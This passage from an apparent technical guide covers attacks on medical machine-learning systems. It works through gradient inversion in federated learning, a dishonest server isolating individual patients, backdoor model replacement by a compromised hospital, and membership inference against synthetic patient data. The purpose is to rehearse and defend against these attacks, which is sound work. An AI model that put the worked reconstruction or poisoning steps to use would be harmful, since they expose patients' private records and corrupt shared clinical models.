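Adversarial training gave the best protection with almost no loss of performance on unaltered recordings, but the test used the same type of attack as the training. Protection can fail to carry over to other attacks. In *SCAR*, a model trained against the forged heart-attack waveform withstood only 3% of ordinary PGD attacks, while training against PGD made a model 90% robust to the forged waveform.

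The results for chest X-rays were worse. When adversarial examples made up 75% of the training data, the EfficientNet's AUC under PGD rose only to 0.60. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) mainly simulated white-box attacks, and it cautions that its defences may need retesting against attackers with more realistic access to the model.

Adversarial training can cause more errors than it prevents, even if it lowers accuracy only slightly. If a hospital reads 100,000 scans a year, a drop of two percentage points in accuracy adds 2,000 errors. If an attacker alters 50 of those scans, the defence can prevent at most 50 errors. Adversarial training may be worthwhile for an insurer's automatic approval system, where many people have a reason to cheat, but it is much harder to justify in an ordinary radiology department.

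### Certified robustness

A certified defence provides a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size will alter the model's answer. In randomised smoothing, the program adds random noise to many copies of a scan, runs the model on each, and takes the most common answer. For two possible answers, the guaranteed distance is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious lower estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used for membership inference. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.98, R is about 0.51.

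R measures the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The perturbation of 0.01 in each of 10,000 pixels has length 1, so this guarantee would not cover it. It would cover a change of 0.005 in every pixel, or of 0.1 in 25 pixels. More noise can extend the guarantee, but noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range may already hide a faint nodule.

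The guarantee is also only that the answer will stay the same, and the answer may have been wrong to begin with. Each scan may need hundreds or thousands of model runs, which can be too slow for live monitoring. The *CPR* study measured an F1 score of 0.632 for randomised smoothing by trying an attack, so that score is not a certified result. The study's own method matched it but does not provide the guarantee.

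### Signing images at the source

Signing an image does not affect the model's accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the device capturing an image compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the file and store the hash securely. The hospital computes the hash again before running the model. Any change to the file, including a perturbation too small to see or a swapped scan, gives a different hash. If the device also signs the hash with a secret key, an attacker who replaces both the image and its hash can't produce a valid signature without that key.

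The check cannot detect anything that happened before capture, such as a patch on the lens, a carefully chosen camera angle or the wrong patient in the scanner. It also cannot detect dishonest billing codes, because the person who enters them is authorised to do so. Legitimate compression and resizing change the hash too, so the hospital has to check the original file before processing it in a system it trusts.

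The main cost is replacing or upgrading equipment. The 2018 paper notes that hospitals are slow to update their systems, citing an estimate that moving to a new set of diagnosis codes took major centres up to 15 years and $20 million. A hospital can start with the connections that carry images outside its control, such as uploads to a vendor's cloud. For images that stay inside the hospital, signing stops most ways of inserting a perturbation and also stops simple swaps, which adversarial training and certified defences cannot do.

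## Attacking models that hospitals train together

In federated learning, hospitals share parameter updates instead of records. Anyone who receives the updates may be able to work out details of the patients whose records were used to compute them. A harmful update from any sender can also damage the model that all the hospitals will use.

### One round of training

A central server coordinates the work, which may take a hundred rounds or more. A typical round has four steps:

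1. The server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, which lists how much every parameter changed.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and adds the average to the model.

In a hypothetical round, the sepsis model's parameter w starts at 0.50. A hospital with 2,000 patients returns an update of +0.03. Two other hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and one returns +0.06 while the other returns 0. The average, weighted by patient count, is +0.03, so the server raises w to 0.53.

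The records stay in the hospitals, so there is no central database for a thief to copy. But each hospital computes its update from patient records, and the update can reveal information about them. Every partner also receives the model's parameters, so it can run the membership and inversion attacks described earlier with white-box access.

Without further protection, the server receives each hospital's update separately. The other hospitals receive only the new model, but they can subtract the old one to get the average update. If only two hospitals take part, each can then subtract its own contribution to get the other's update.

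*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish project that was not extended, partly because of this risk. Two health-care providers had used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the parameters each provider shared might contain sensitive information, and that another participant might be able to reconstruct it, though not easily. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

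### Recovering one record by division

In the simplest case, an attacker can recover a patient's record exactly. A fully connected layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. For a patient with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, one unit in the layer computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Let d be the rate at which the loss changes when z changes. The gradient for w₁ is then d × x₁, the gradient for w₂ is d × x₂, and the gradient for the bias is d itself. The attacker can therefore recover each measurement by division:

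input = weight gradient / bias gradient

Suppose a hospital trains on one patient and the weight gradients are 0.16 and 0.04, with a bias gradient of 0.2. The patient's measurements, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.16/0.2 = 0.8 and 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. If the hospital sends the parameter changes from a single training step instead of the gradients, the division gives the same answer because the step size cancels.

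Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that this works for any network that begins with fully connected layers, as long as the relevant gradients are not all zero. Models that use ages and laboratory results often begin this way, and the Swedish project used this kind of data.

The division no longer recovers a patient's measurements when the batch (the group of records used in one training step) includes a second patient. If the second patient's measurements are 0.2 and 0.6 and their bias gradient is 0.1, the averaged gradients are 0.09 and 0.05 for the weights and 0.15 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives 0.60 and 0.33, which match neither patient's measurements.

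An attacker who can't recover a patient's whole record may still learn the diagnosis. In a common type of classifier, the last layer's bias gradient for each diagnosis is its predicted probability, minus 1 if that diagnosis is correct. If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the second is correct, the gradients are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2, and the attacker can identify the diagnosis by the only negative number.

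A language model's gradients can reveal the words in a note. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) point out in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that the word-lookup layer has non-zero gradients only for words in the training text. An attacker who sees these gradients gets an unordered list of the words, which may be hard to turn back into sentences but could still include the name of an HIV drug.

### Reconstruction by matching gradients

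Image networks rarely begin with a fully connected layer, so an attacker usually has to search for the scan. Zhu and colleagues introduced the basic method, which has four steps:

1. The attacker creates an image of random noise and guesses a label for it.
2. The attacker runs this image through the same model and computes its gradient.
3. The attacker measures how far this gradient is from the one the hospital sent.
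4. The attacker adjusts the image and label to reduce the difference, then repeats the process from step 2.

A gradient depends on the particular records in the batch, unlike the class score used to invert a finished model, so an input whose gradient closely matches the shared one can reveal an individual scan.

Zhu and colleagues recovered small photographs and handwritten digits almost perfectly, and most of the words in three sentences from a language model's gradients. This was much easier because they attacked the models before training, when the parameters were still random, and had altered the image network to make its gradients easier to match.

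Geiping and colleagues extended the attack to trained networks and larger photographs. They compared the direction of the two gradients and ignored their size, because the size mostly reflects how far training has progressed. Their attack looks for the image x that minimises

1 − cos(g(x), g*) + α × TV(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient from the attacker's image and g* is the hospital's. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. TV(x) is a penalty on speckled images, and α sets its weight. The attack recovered several recognisable images from a gradient averaged over 100. Results varied greatly between photographs, and the attack recovered almost nothing from one of a black swan, so a test on a single scan can easily miss a vulnerability.

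### Why many early attacks would fail in practice

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* that early successes relied on unrealistic conditions. Studies often assumed that a participant put all its data into one batch and took one training step before sending the result. A hospital with 5,120 scans and a batch size of 32 takes 160 steps in each pass through its data. The server then receives the combined effect of 160 gradients, each computed at slightly different parameters.

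Du and colleagues measured how extra steps affected reconstructions of four CIFAR-10 photographs. They used a perceptual distance called LPIPS, where a lower number means a closer reconstruction, and considered images above 0.1 nearly unrecognisable. The distance was 0.02 after one step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. The attack also failed as the number of batches grew, even when the attacker knew the batch size and other training settings.

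Large images and large batches also make reconstruction harder. The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 pixels across in batches of fewer than 30, but worked poorly beyond that. The number of parameters in the model also limits reconstruction. A batch of 64 scans, each 512 pixels across, contains about 16.8 million pixel values. If the model has only 10 million parameters, different batches can produce the same gradient, so an attacker who matches it perfectly may still have the wrong scans.

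Reconstructed images can also lose important details. Du and colleagues recovered the outlines of clocks but not the time they showed. A reconstructed X-ray might show the shape of the chest but not a nodule, although their experiments did not include medical images.

Their claim that hospitals can easily defend themselves is less convincing. They found that simple processing, such as rounding the numbers in an update, defeated leading attacks with little loss of accuracy. But *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had shown that an attacker can adapt to such defences by training a separate model, on other data, to turn gradients back into images or text. A tester should assume the attacker knows which defence the hospitals use.

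### Experiments with medical images

Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested the attack on chest X-rays and retinal photographs in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* They simulated nine hospitals. Eight had between 8 and 512 training images and used batches of four or eight, and the ninth had a single image. Each hospital trained for 100 rounds, going through its images once per round.

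Only the hospital with one image leaked data. The attacker could identify that image among all the training and validation images. For the other hospitals, the reconstructions were no closer to the real images than the attacker's starting point, an average X-ray or retinal photograph made from public data.

The attack started from the average X-ray, which already had a structural similarity of 0.37 to the real one, so a reconstruction with a score of 0.37 shows no leak. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that an image can be unrecognisable even at about 0.5. Reconstructions from later rounds looked more like real X-rays, but those from the larger hospitals matched no scan in the training data.

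The attack exploited *batch normalisation*, in which a network rescales its internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch. The network keeps running averages of these statistics, and hospitals may send them along with the update. A common rule is

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch average

A server that sent out an average of 0.50 and got back 0.53 can work out that the batch average was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. If the batch held one scan, 0.80 describes that scan alone. Valadi and colleagues used this calculation to strengthen the attack, but they could also estimate the statistics from other images, so keeping the averages inside the hospital removes one clue but does not rule out the attack.

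Valadi and colleagues then tested modern image networks on images 224 pixels across, under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each update came from one image and one training step, and the attacker knew the image's label. Only one of five networks leaked a partly recognisable image, and when a second image was added to the batch, the reconstruction was almost all noise. Three networks that locate objects in photographs also resisted the attack under normal training.

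These results are somewhat reassuring for a consortium of large hospitals, but they are not conclusive for medicine. Valadi and colleagues used only one target image per setting. They say that common medical-imaging setups, such as small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. They also excluded attackers who have learned what such images generally look like. That is a considerable exclusion in radiology, where an attacker could learn this from the hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays that anyone can download.

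Both studies examined updates one at a time, whereas a server may receive 100 updates computed from the same patients. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites attacks that accumulate leakage over several rounds, and attacks on large batches and language models. Hatamizadeh's whole team worked at NVIDIA, and several of Valadi's colleagues work at Scaleout Systems. Both companies develop federated learning software.

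Studies differ on when the risk is highest. Du and colleagues found that attacks worked only early in training, while Hatamizadeh and colleagues got better images late in training. The two studies used different attacks and models, so a tester should save updates from both stages.

### A server that cheats

The experiments above assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the rules. A dishonest server can change the model before sending it out, so that the hospitals' updates reveal more.

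The server can use this method to separate the two patients whose gradients blended together earlier. It sets up two units in the first layer. The first responds to every patient, and the second responds only when a patient's second measurement exceeds 0.4. The server also makes the later layers treat both units alike. The first unit's gradients are the same mixture as before, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.15. The second unit's gradients come only from the second patient and are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. Subtracting the second set from the first leaves 0.08, 0.02 and 0.10. Dividing the first two of these numbers by the third gives 0.8 and 0.2, the first patient's exact measurements.

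With many such units, a server can separate many patients in one batch. Du and colleagues describe a version that sorts images by a property such as brightness. They regard these attacks as impractical because the server has to add a strange layer or alter many parameters, which hospitals could easily notice.

Newer attacks try to avoid detection. In *ARES* (2026), the server changes only the parameters and leaves the agreed network design alone. A criminal who briefly breaks into the server could carry out this attack even if the operator is honest. *MAUI* (2025) considers hospitals that train, and share gradients for, only the last part of a model, and it requires the altered parameters to pass an anomaly check. *Hear No Evil* (2025) examines how hospitals can detect a dishonest server. Whether a hospital would catch one therefore depends on which check it runs and whether the attacker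 has planned for it.

Two simple checks would catch the cruder attacks. Hospitals can compare checksums of the models they receive, which would reveal whether the server sent one of them a different version. Each hospital can also test the model on its own validation scans before training, because a model with large-scale changes will probably perform badly.

A partner hospital can mount a similar attack. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes a participant that sends manipulated updates to make the others' data easier to reconstruct. The study reports that standard defences, whether meant to protect privacy or to block harmful updates, can fail or even increase the leak.

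### A hospital that sends a harmful update

The second type of attack damages the model. Abtahi and colleagues assume one compromised institution among many honest ones. One can be enough because a single extreme update can shift the average. Suppose nine hospitals send an update of 0.1 for some parameter and the tenth sends 5.0. The mean is (9 × 0.1 + 5.0)/10 = 0.59, almost six times what the honest hospitals sent.

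An attacker can also choose the result. To change the parameter by −0.4, the attacker needs all ten updates to add up to −4.0. The honest ones contribute 0.9, so the attacker sends −4.9. Doing this for every parameter replaces the shared model with one the attacker has prepared, such as a model with a backdoor. Researchers call this *model replacement*. The attacker can't see the honest updates in advance, but they are usually small late in training, so multiplying the desired change by the number of hospitals gets close enough.

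Limiting the size of updates weakens this attack. If the server caps every update at 0.5, the mean in the first example falls from 0.59 to 0.14. The attacker can still push the model a little in every round, although the honest hospitals' training may push it back.

If the server weights each hospital's update by its number of records, the attacker can also lie about that number. Suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 records each and one of them claims 9,000. Its update then counts for half of the average. A limit on update size would not expose the lie, so the consortium needs to agree on the weights beforehand.

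Shejwalkar and others, cited by Valadi and colleagues, found that several poisoning attacks did much less damage under realistic conditions than in earlier studies. This is reassuring for services with thousands of participants, where an attacker may control only a tiny fraction of them, but less so for a consortium of ten hospitals, where a single dishonest partner makes up 10% of the participants.

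### Robust averaging and unusual hospitals

Robust averaging limits the influence of extreme updates. For each parameter, the server can take the median of the updates, or drop the highest and lowest values before calculating the mean. The table shows what happens to one parameter in a consortium of ten hospitals (all numbers are invented).

| Updates | Mean | Median | Mean without the highest and lowest |
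|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of 0.1, one malicious of 5.0 | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nine of 0.1, one honest of 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Eight of 0.1, two malicious of 5.0 | 1.08 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Five of 0.1, five malicious of 5.0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The second row shows the main drawback. A children's hospital may send an unusual update because its patients are different, and the median discards that update just as it discards an attack. The hospital then helps to train a model that has learned little from its patients and may work poorly for them, even though learning from varied patients is one of the main reasons to train a model together.

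Robust averaging can also miss a careful attacker. In the toy sepsis model with a backdoor, nine honest hospitals whose notes never contain the trigger phrase would send 0 for the trigger's parameter, v, so the median would be 0 and block the attack. But in a real network, an attacker can spread the change over thousands of parameters, keeping the change to each within the range of the honest updates.

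### Hiding the updates

*Secure aggregation* gives the server the total of the hospitals' updates without revealing any single one. In one method, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A and B share the number 4, A and C share 2, and B and C share 3. They send

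- A: 0.1 + 4 + 2 = 6.1
- B: 0.2 − 4 + 3 = −0.8
- C: 0.3 − 2 − 3 = −4.7

The total is 0.6, which is correct because every secret number cancels out. Real systems draw the numbers from a huge range, so that a masked update reveals nothing, and they can finish the round if a hospital loses its connection. Homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add encrypted numbers, serves the same purpose. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) suggests that either method would presumably stop eavesdroppers completely.

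A dishonest server may still get around secure aggregation. If it alters the model so that only one hospital's patients affect a certain parameter, the other hospitals all send 0 for it, and the total is that one hospital's value. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes letting the server learn the total for a parameter only if at least a set number of honest participants contributed to it. The server still learns which parameters each participant changed, and with some language models this could reveal which words occurred in that participant's data.

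Secure aggregation also hides attackers. Suppose C is malicious and its update is 5.0. After masking, it sends 5.0 − 2 − 3 = 0, which looks less suspicious than the honest hospitals' 6.1 and −0.8. The server cannot take a median of the updates or limit the size of C's because it never sees the individual updates. The hospitals have to decide how much of their updates to expose in order to detect an attacker.

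### Checking updates without revealing them

Cryptography can enforce a size limit on updates that the server cannot see. Each hospital attaches a mathematical proof that its update is below the limit, and the server rejects any update without a valid proof. This stops oversized updates but not small harmful ones, and it adds computation.

The server can also compare groups. Suppose 20 hospitals form four groups of five and use secure aggregation within each group. Three groups have an average update of 0.1, and the group with the attacker has an average of (4 × 0.1 + 5.0)/5 = 1.08. The server can discard that group, but it then loses the updates from four honest hospitals. Each hospital also has less privacy when its update is combined with four others instead of 19.

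The server can identify an attacker by checking the hospitals' updates in overlapping groups. Valadi and colleagues cite one such method, FedGT, which is based on how laboratories test pooled blood samples. For example, nine hospitals could be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with the server receiving the total of the updates for each row and each column. If only the second row and the third column look wrong, the hospital where they cross is the suspect. The six totals are not enough to work out the nine separate updates, though they reveal more than a single total would.

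Another option is to have a separate trusted organisation, or a sealed area of a computer chip, open the individual updates, check them and release only the average. This allows any kind of robust averaging but creates a new target, because an attacker who breaks in gets every update.

Hospitals can also test the combined model on their own patients after each round and vote on whether to keep it, without revealing their updates. The vote would catch a model that has become worse for one hospital's patients, but it would miss a backdoor, and it wouldn't show who was responsible. If each hospital has to keep a signed copy of its updates, investigators can examine them when something goes wrong.

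### Rehearsing both attacks

A consortium can test for both attacks before it uses any patient data. For the privacy test, it runs the planned software and settings on public records instead of patient records. The tester attacks the hospital that will have the fewest records and take the fewest training steps, because a result for the average hospital could miss a leak there. If the model's first layer is fully connected, the tester tries division before gradient matching.

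The tester also needs to show that the attack works on an easy target, such as a simulated hospital with a single record and one training step. If the attack cannot recover even that record, its failure on other targets is weak evidence that they are safe. Valadi and colleagues found one network for which the attack failed at ordinary numerical precision but succeeded when the computer kept more decimal places.

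The tester should report how much closer the reconstructions are to the real records than the attacker's starting point was, and include the closest-match comparison described for model inversion. If the hospitals plan to use a defence, the tester should adapt the attack to it, even if the defence was designed for medicine. One such defence is the one that Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) tested on several types of medical image in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*. Adding noise to the updates also reduces leakage, but it makes the model less accurate.

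During the rehearsal, the organisers test the response to a dishonest server by sending one hospital an altered model, without warning its staff, and checking whether anyone notices.

For the integrity test, one hospital plays the attacker. It sends a huge update in one run, attempts model replacement with a harmless trigger in another, and plants the same trigger gradually in a third, using updates that stay within the limits. The tester records the attack success rate and the model's accuracy at each hospital. The tester also does a run with no attacker but with one hospital whose patients differ from the rest, to measure how much robust averaging reduces accuracy for those patients. If the hospitals intend to use secure aggregation, the tester should switch it on, since a defence that needs to read individual updates will not work with it.

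The partners can use the results to set the project's rules. If updates based on fewer than 50 records leak patient data, for example, a small clinic should wait until it has 50 new records before it contributes. The partners also need to agree on how many hospitals must take part in each round, who may see individual updates, and who can suspend a member. The server should keep a copy of the model from every round so that the hospitals can return to an earlier version if they discover an attack.

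## Testing synthetic patient data for leakage

Health agencies release synthetic data so that researchers can work with realistic records without seeing real ones. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) lists examples including US COVID-19 records, English cancer data and French hospital claims. A publisher can't recall a released file or count the queries people run on it, so any testing has to come before release. The paper cites a review which found that many studies using synthetic data to protect privacy had not assessed whether it did.

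### How generators make records

A generator learns patterns from real records and draws new rows. The simplest generator counts how often each value occurs in each column and draws every column separately, so a synthetic patient may take insulin without having diabetes. A Bayesian network also learns which columns depend on each other, so it can draw a diagnosis first and then a drug that treats it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one that makes rows and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real records, and makes new records by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. A language model writes each row one token at a time.

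The patterns in synthetic data come from real patients, even though none of these methods ties a synthetic row to a particular patient and vendors often present the output as anonymous for that reason. If only one person in the training data has a certain diagnosis code, a generator that takes its codes from the data can only have learned the code from that person.

Synthetic data can leak patient information in three ways. A row may exactly or nearly copy a real record. The file as a whole may show that a known person was in the training data, even if no row resembles their record. The file may also help an attacker who knows part of someone's record to guess other details in it, such as an HIV diagnosis.

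### Distance to the closest real record

The most common privacy test measures the distance to the closest record (DCR). For each synthetic row, the tester finds the most similar row in the training data and adds up the differences between the two. A distance of 0 means an exact copy.

Synthetic records can be close to training records without leakage, because many healthy people of the same age have similar records. Testers therefore use a holdout set of real patients who were not in the training data. In one test, the synthetic data pass if the 5th percentile of their distances to the training data is at least as large as the same figure for the holdout set. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes measuring the share of synthetic rows that are closer to a training record than to a holdout record. If the two sets are the same size, a share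 near 50% suggests that the synthetic data are not biased towards the training records. Some testers also count exact matches.

All of these can miss one badly exposed patient. For example, a hospital might generate 1,000 synthetic rows, one of which reproduces the record of the only patient under 30 with a rare heart disease.

| Measure | Without the copied row | With the copied row | Needed to pass |
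|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 2.000 | 1.998 | No fixed limit |
| 5th percentile of distances | 0.80 | 0.79 | At least 0.78, the holdout figure |
| Share closer to training data | 49.9% | 50.0% | About 50% |
| Exact matches | 2 | 3 | At most 3, the holdout figure |

The dataset passes every test. The other matches are harmless, because they are ordinary patients whose records many people share.

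Deleting exact matches before release is not a safe remedy. The 2021 paper warns that a record's absence from a large enough synthetic dataset can reveal that the record was in the training data. If the file contains nearly every common combination of age, sex and diagnosis except one, an attacker can guess that the missing combination was deleted because it matched a real patient.

The measure can also exaggerate the risk. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that where real records cluster closely, synthetic ones will fall near them even if no single patient had much influence on the generator.

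### Datasets that pass and still leak

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, checked whether distance tests detect datasets that an attacker can exploit. They used three older generators to produce more than 10,000 synthetic datasets from three collections of census and bank records. In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed both the DCR test and a stricter one that added exact matches and a second distance measure. Membership attacks still worked on many of the targeted records.

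Those targets were records the team expected to be vulnerable, which could have exaggerated the problem, so for one combination they attacked all 1,000 records in the training data. The attack's AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200, although every synthetic dataset had passed. They used 1,000 test datasets for each record, so scores that high are very unlikely to be due to chance.

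Two newer generators, both diffusion models, had the same problem. All ten datasets from each model passed the DCR test, but an attack with black-box access identified more than 5% of training-set members for most of the datasets, with no false positives. With access to the generator's parameters, the attack identified more than 20% for all ten datasets from one model and for more than half of those from the other. However, each test included only 200 non-members, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

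Distance is the wrong thing to measure, as one record in the census data shows. Only one person had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets from one generator when the training data included that person, and in none when it did not. An attacker can therefore infer whether the person was in the training data by looking for the country. A distance test could not detect this leak because the rows containing the value differed from the person's record in other columns and were not the closest rows to it. A rare diagnosis code could expose a patient in the same way.

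Yao and colleagues also report that the attack worked equally well on datasets that passed and datasets that failed, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the combination with the most failures, they compared the datasets that passed with the full set, 88% of which had passed, so the two results would have been similar anyway.

The training sets were small and the data were not medical, so the rate of 54 in 1,000 does not apply to a hospital's release. The experiments do show that passing a distance test is very weak evidence of privacy. Failing one is still informative, since it can reveal a generator that mostly copies its training data. Developers still rely on DCR. For example, *LLM-TabLogic* (2025), which presents a generator guided by a language model, uses it to quantify privacy.

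### Fitting the generator with and without a patient

A stronger test measures how the synthetic data change when the training data include a particular patient. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, used this approach in what they describe as the first quantitative evaluation of how much privacy people gain when an organisation publishes synthetic data in place of the real records. The test has five steps:

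1. The tester picks a target patient and collects records of similar people.
2. The tester draws many samples from those records and fits the generator to each sample twice, once with the target's record and once without it.
3. Each fitted generator produces synthetic datasets, which the tester reduces to a list of numbers, such as column averages, the count of each category and the correlations between columns.
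4. The tester trains a classifier to tell from these numbers whether the target was in the training data.
5. The tester tries the classifier on new synthetic datasets, half of which come from generators fitted with the target's record.

Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" for 70 of 100 new datasets made with the target's record and for 10 of 100 made without it. The attacker's advantage is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. With the real data, the attacker could look the patient up, for an advantage of 1. Stadler and colleagues call the difference between the two advantages, here 0.40, the privacy gain. A gain of 1 means that the attacker learns nothing from the synthetic data about whether the patient's record was in the real data, and a gain of 0 means that the synthetic data protect the patient no better than the real data.

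They tested three generators on samples of 1,000 Texas hospital records. Five randomly chosen patients had a privacy gain close to 1. Five others with unusual records, such as very high charges or an unusually high risk of death, had much lower gains. With one set of summary numbers, four of these five had an average gain below 0.8 with every generator, and one of the four had a gain below 0.005 with a GAN.

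Exposure also depended on the generator and on which numbers the attacker examined. Three of the unusual patients had a gain below 0.3 with the GAN, but the same attack was less effective against the simple column-by-column generator. So a hospital can't test one generator and assume the same patients will be safe with another.

*TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) turned this approach into a toolbox in which the tester specifies what the attacker knows about the data and the generator, and what the attacker wants to learn. It also added a new kind of summary. The program picks random groups of columns and, for each group, counts the synthetic rows that match the target on every column. For a 34-year-old woman with lupus who takes warfarin, one count might cover age and diagnosis, and another diagnosis and drug. In the paper's experiments, these counts worked better than the earlier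 summaries.

The approach also shows when a near-copy is a leak. Houssiau and colleagues explain that a synthetic row identical to a patient's record is a leak only if the generator is more likely to produce it when that patient was in the training data than when they were not. The young heart patient's record would probably meet that condition, but the record of a healthy 40-year-old with no diagnoses would not.

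*Synth-MIA* (2025), which presents a rival toolbox, criticizes TAPAS for requiring the generator's design and training settings, which a real attacker may not have. A hospital that tests its own generator has both, and an attacker may have them too if the release names the software. The same study found that RealTabFormer, a generator built on the type of network used in language models, produced the data with the highest average privacy risk.

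### Finding where a generator overfits

An attacker who cannot refit the generator can look for places where the synthetic data are suspiciously crowded. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, developed a method called DOMIAS for this. The attacker needs only the synthetic file, the target's record and a reference set of real records from a similar population:

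score = density of synthetic records around the target / density of reference records around the target

If 6 in 1,000 synthetic records resemble a patient with a rare combination of drugs, compared with 1 in 1,000 reference records, the score is 6, which suggests that the generator overfitted to that patient. For a patient with a common combination, the figures might be 42 and 40 in 1,000, which gives a score of 1.05. An attacker who looked only at the synthetic data would instead suspect that the second patient's record was in the training data, because more synthetic records resemble it.

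Van Breugel and colleagues tried the attack on synthetic versions of about 40,000 heart-failure records. It worked significantly better on a small group of patients who took angiotensin II receptor blockers, a type of blood-pressure drug, than on patients overall. Most older attacks made that group look safer than average, so a tester who used one would have underestimated the risk to those patients.

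In their other experiments, the attack worked better when the attacker had more synthetic rows, and did little better than guessing when the generator had learned from many real records. They advise publishers to release the synthetic data without the generator and to limit the number of rows. They also warn against treating poor performance by DOMIAS as proof that the data is private.

### What a public competition found

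The MIDST challenge invited outsiders to attack synthetic tables from diffusion models. Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* that 71 participants made more than 700 submissions. Each generator learned from 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank, and in some tracks also from linked tables about the bank's clients. The table shows the share of members that the best attack found at a false-positive rate of 10%, where guessing would find 10%.

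| Attacker's access | Single table | Linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |
| Synthetic data and the generator's parameters | 46% | 35% |

Releasing the generator nearly doubled the success rate on single tables, which supports the advice to publish only the data.

The black-box results are modest. On a single table, if half the candidate records were in the training data, about 71% of those the best attacker named would be too, but this falls to about 2.5% if only 1% of candidates were. However, the scoring did not show whether some records were much easier to identify than others. The attackers also had to recognise single transactions, whereas an attacker with hospital data could use any of a patient's visits.

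A test can easily miss leakage if the attackers lack skill. When attackers had access to the generator for linked tables, only the winning team did significantly better than guessing. Without that team, the organisers might have concluded that those generators were safe. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) reports that existing attacks on image diffusion models did not work on tables, so the team had to develop its own.

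The two single-table generators were TabDDPM and TabSyn. Most teams attacked TabDDPM, and the few that attacked both had more success against it. Researchers have studied attacks on TabSyn's type of model less, so Shafieinejad and colleagues do not conclude that TabSyn is safer.

### Guessing a hidden attribute

An attacker who knows some details about a person can train a model on synthetic data to predict a sensitive attribute of that person. To measure leakage, the tester has to subtract the attacker's success rate on similar people outside the generator's training data from the success rate on people in it, as with the warfarin model.

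Suppose a model trained on synthetic data predicts whether patients have HIV. If it is right for 84% of the patients whose records were used to train the generator and for 82% of similar patients whose records were not, the leak is 2 percentage points.

Stadler and colleagues made this comparison for the five unusual Texas patients. Replacing the real data with synthetic data removed almost all the attacker's advantage in inferring how long a patient had stayed in hospital, but made little difference for inferring race. For the patient they examined in detail, the attacker had only a small advantage in inferring race even with the real data. There was little advantage to remove, so reporting only the privacy gain would have made the synthetic data look dangerous.

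Houssiau and colleagues instead assign the target's sensitive attribute at random before fitting the generator, so an attacker cannot infer it from the target's other details. Any success above chance must then come from the target's own record.

Pilgram and colleagues asked 13 privacy specialists to rate recommendations. The panel agreed that testers should compare an attacker's success on people in the data (members) with success on people outside it (non-members), and that a large relative increase is unacceptable only if the attacker's absolute success is also high. For example, if an attacker correctly guesses a rare disease for 3% of members and 1% of non-members, membership triples the success rate, but the attacker is still wrong about 97% of members.

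The panel considered harm to people whose records are not in the original data a question for a broader ethical framework. For example, a synthetic dataset may show that nearly everyone who attends a certain clinic has HIV, which exposes even patients who enrolled after the hospital collected the data. The hospital can prevent this by removing the clinic's name, but a leakage test will not detect the risk.

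### Copies of medical images

*Mace* (Xu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) describes an institution that has to decide whether to release synthetic images or the model that generates them, and how many images to release. It also has to assess how vulnerable either would be to membership inference. A hospital that wants to share artificial scans faces the same decisions.

Releasing a complete GAN is particularly risky because its second network has learned to recognise real images and tends to give higher scores to scans from its training data. According to Xu and colleagues, an attack that uses those scores was the most successful known against GANs when they wrote. Users who only want to create images do not need the second network.

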